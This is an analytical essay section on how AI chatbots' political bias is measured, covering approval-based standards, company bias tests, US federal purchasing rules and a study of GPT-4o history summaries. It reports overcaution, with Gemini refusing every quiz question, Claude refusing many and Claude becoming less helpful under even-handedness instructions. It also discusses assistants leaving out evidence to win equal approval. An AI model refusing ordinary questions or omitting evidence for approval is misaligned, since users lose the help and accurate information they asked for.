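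### What approval leaves out

People can approve of an answer that is wrong. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased. Partly for this reason, Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, such as whether people favor a carbon tax, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They suspect their standard would still encourage accuracy, because conservatives should notice an answer that misleads people in liberals' favor and mark it down. They leave testing this to future research.

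That check works only for mistakes that one side notices and resents. Approval won't fall if an assistant gives everyone the same wrong murder rate and neither side knows the right one, or if its answer leaves out something neither side thought to ask about. For example, an answer about burglary could give a fair paragraph to each resident's view of the mayor but omit the share of burglaries that victims report, which is the number the residents actually disagree about.

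Aiming for equal approval creates a worse problem, because it can give an assistant a reason to leave out evidence that would narrow a disagreement. A balanced answer to Alice and Bob on the death penalty might describe one study that found deterrence and one that didn't. Both could reasonably call it fair, but it would widen the gap between them from 60 points to 75. Adding a survey that convinced both of them that most experts doubt deterrence would bring the gap down to 51 points, but Bob would also learn that he had misjudged the experts, and he might like the answer less.

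Researchers could measure how serious this problem is by planting errors and omissions in balanced answers and checking whether approval drops. Until then, approval seems useful for deciding how an assistant should word an answer and which values it should mention, but a poor guide to what the evidence shows.

It is also hard to decide which positions count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest including a position when enough people hold it, even if it is implausible. That makes sense for disagreements about values, but on factual questions it would present a popular falsehood as one of the sides, which risks false balance.

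### What the companies promise and how they measure it

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, includes a rule to apply the same reasoning and standards across similar situations. In its example, a geometry proof should get the same grade whether the student is called Mike or Maria. On politics, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes ChatGPT as "objective by default, with the user in control", and as designed not to nudge people by hiding relevant facts or viewpoints. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company also promises never to deliberately compromise that objectivity through its own background instructions to ChatGPT.

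These commitments weigh against adopting the user's likelihoods. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) allows a model to mirror a user's tone but requires its reasoning, coverage and facts to stay neutral.

OpenAI checks this with about 500 questions on 100 topics. It asks about each topic in five ways, from a charged liberal version to a charged conservative one. On the US border, one version complains of "racist border militarization" and another claims that the country "is being invaded". GPT-5 then grades each answer for five faults:

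- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI's older models scored as high as 0.138 on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models were least neutral when answering charged liberal questions.

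OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias, but that total includes replies about recipes and computer code. If one reply in a hundred concerned politics, up to 1% of those political replies could be biased. The larger weakness is that GPT-5 grades each answer separately, so answers to an angry liberal and an angry conservative could both score well while giving different accounts of what the same statistic shows.

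Anthropic has published its paired test, which can catch some differences of this kind, so outside researchers can run it too. Anthropic also publishes the background instructions it gives Claude, which include a passage on even-handedness. When Phan and colleagues tested those instructions, sentiment consistency rose and helpfulness fell by about as much. The instructions apparently made Claude more balanced partly by making it more cautious.

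Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports on two political quizzes that researchers gave to seven chatbots around September 2025. Google's Gemini refused every question, explaining that as an AI it has no political beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused many. Refusing to pick a quiz answer is reasonable, but an assistant that won't discuss what the evidence shows can't help a user weigh it.

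xAI's owner, Elon Musk, has intervened directly in Grok's answers. In July 2025, Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilization was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". Yet Brookings found that Grok had moved right on one of two political quizzes and still came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other.

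Rankings of the models depend heavily on the test. In Stray and colleagues' PARETO dataset, Grok 4.1 was the only model whose default answers didn't favor either side, though neither side liked its answers much. Grok 4.3 did worst on Anthropic's test, but some of the difference may come from changes to the model between versions. Brookings knows of no shared measure of political bias across the industry. Without one, a company can choose the test on which its own model looks best.

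### What the federal rules require

US rules on model neutrality cover the models that federal agencies buy, and don't regulate the assistants that the public uses. They come from an order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, and agencies apply it by following the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The order sets two principles:

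- *Truth-seeking*: models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- *Ideological neutrality*: models must be nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

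Every new federal contract for a language model must include these principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Sellers have to provide an acceptable use policy, technical documentation, user guidance and a way to report violations. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, including tests with paired political prompts. They can cancel the contract of a seller that refuses to correct a violation. In May, the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) put the requirements into that department's contracts. The government-wide guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

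The rules don't settle whose standard to use. The first principle comes closest to expert consensus, but it leaves open who decides which information is reliable, and people often disagree about that. The second concerns what developers intend, so it applies less to an unintended slant that a model picked up from its training data. It also permits partisan answers when the user's prompt calls for them. That exception could perhaps cover an assistant that accepts a resident's assumption about unreported burglaries, although the resident asked for the facts.

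Critics also doubt that the order itself is neutral. Brookings points out that the order lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among its examples of ideological bias. Whether systemic racism exists in, say, mortgage lending is partly a factual question, and a seller that wants to keep its contract may prefer that its model give little information about the evidence.

### One slant for everyone

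A shared standard may make people less divided but slant their views in the same direction. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether accurate AI summaries can shift people's politics. They had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some people read summaries from Wikipedia. The rest read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o, written with no political instructions, with a liberal framing or with a conservative one. Afterwards, people gave their views on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

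| Summary | Average opinion |
| --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |

Opinion was 0.10 points (0.14 standard deviations) further left after the default summaries than after Wikipedia's. The effect is small and wasn't statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that the team had picked little-known events and would probably have found no effect with a well-known one like the 11 September attacks. Karell also said that small effects might accumulate over many uses of a chatbot, but nobody has tested this.

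Showing everyone the same slant doesn't necessarily bring people together, either. The liberal framing moved liberals left by 0.21 points and conservatives left by 0.19, so the gap between them stayed about the same. The conservative framing moved conservatives right by 0.17 points and had no detectable effect on liberals, which would widen the gap.

The strongest reason to worry is that when everyone relies on one assistant, nothing offsets its errors. If ten newspapers each lean by 0.10 points in random directions, their average lean will typically be only about 0.03, whereas a single assistant with the same lean would expose everyone to the full 0.10. Asking a second assistant may not help much, since four of the five models that Stray and colleagues tested leaned the same way. Burn-Murdoch welcomed chatbots that pull people toward moderate and expert-aligned views, but he assumed that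 those views are good ones to hold.

The reply is that every source has some slant, including the Wikipedia articles in the history study. Shu and colleagues showed that GPT-4o's summaries led to more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's, but not which was closer to a fair account. If an assistant gives everyone the same answer, a single audit covers all users, and critics can quote and dispute the answer in public. If it adapts to each user, the two residents never see each other's answers, and neither has reason to suspect a slant. Conlon and Schwardmann's results also suggest that people can learn to discount a bias they expect.

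This is a good argument for uniform answers, but knowing that an assistant leans left overall isn't enough to correct for it. In the PARETO data, most default answers on school vouchers pleased conservatives more than liberals, so a reader who adjusted every answer to the right would make those answers worse. A warning about bias can also make true corrections less effective, as the warning about ChatGPT did in the experiment on economic beliefs. Companies would have to publish results for each issue and update them with each new version, because answers can change overnight, as Grok's did in July 2025.
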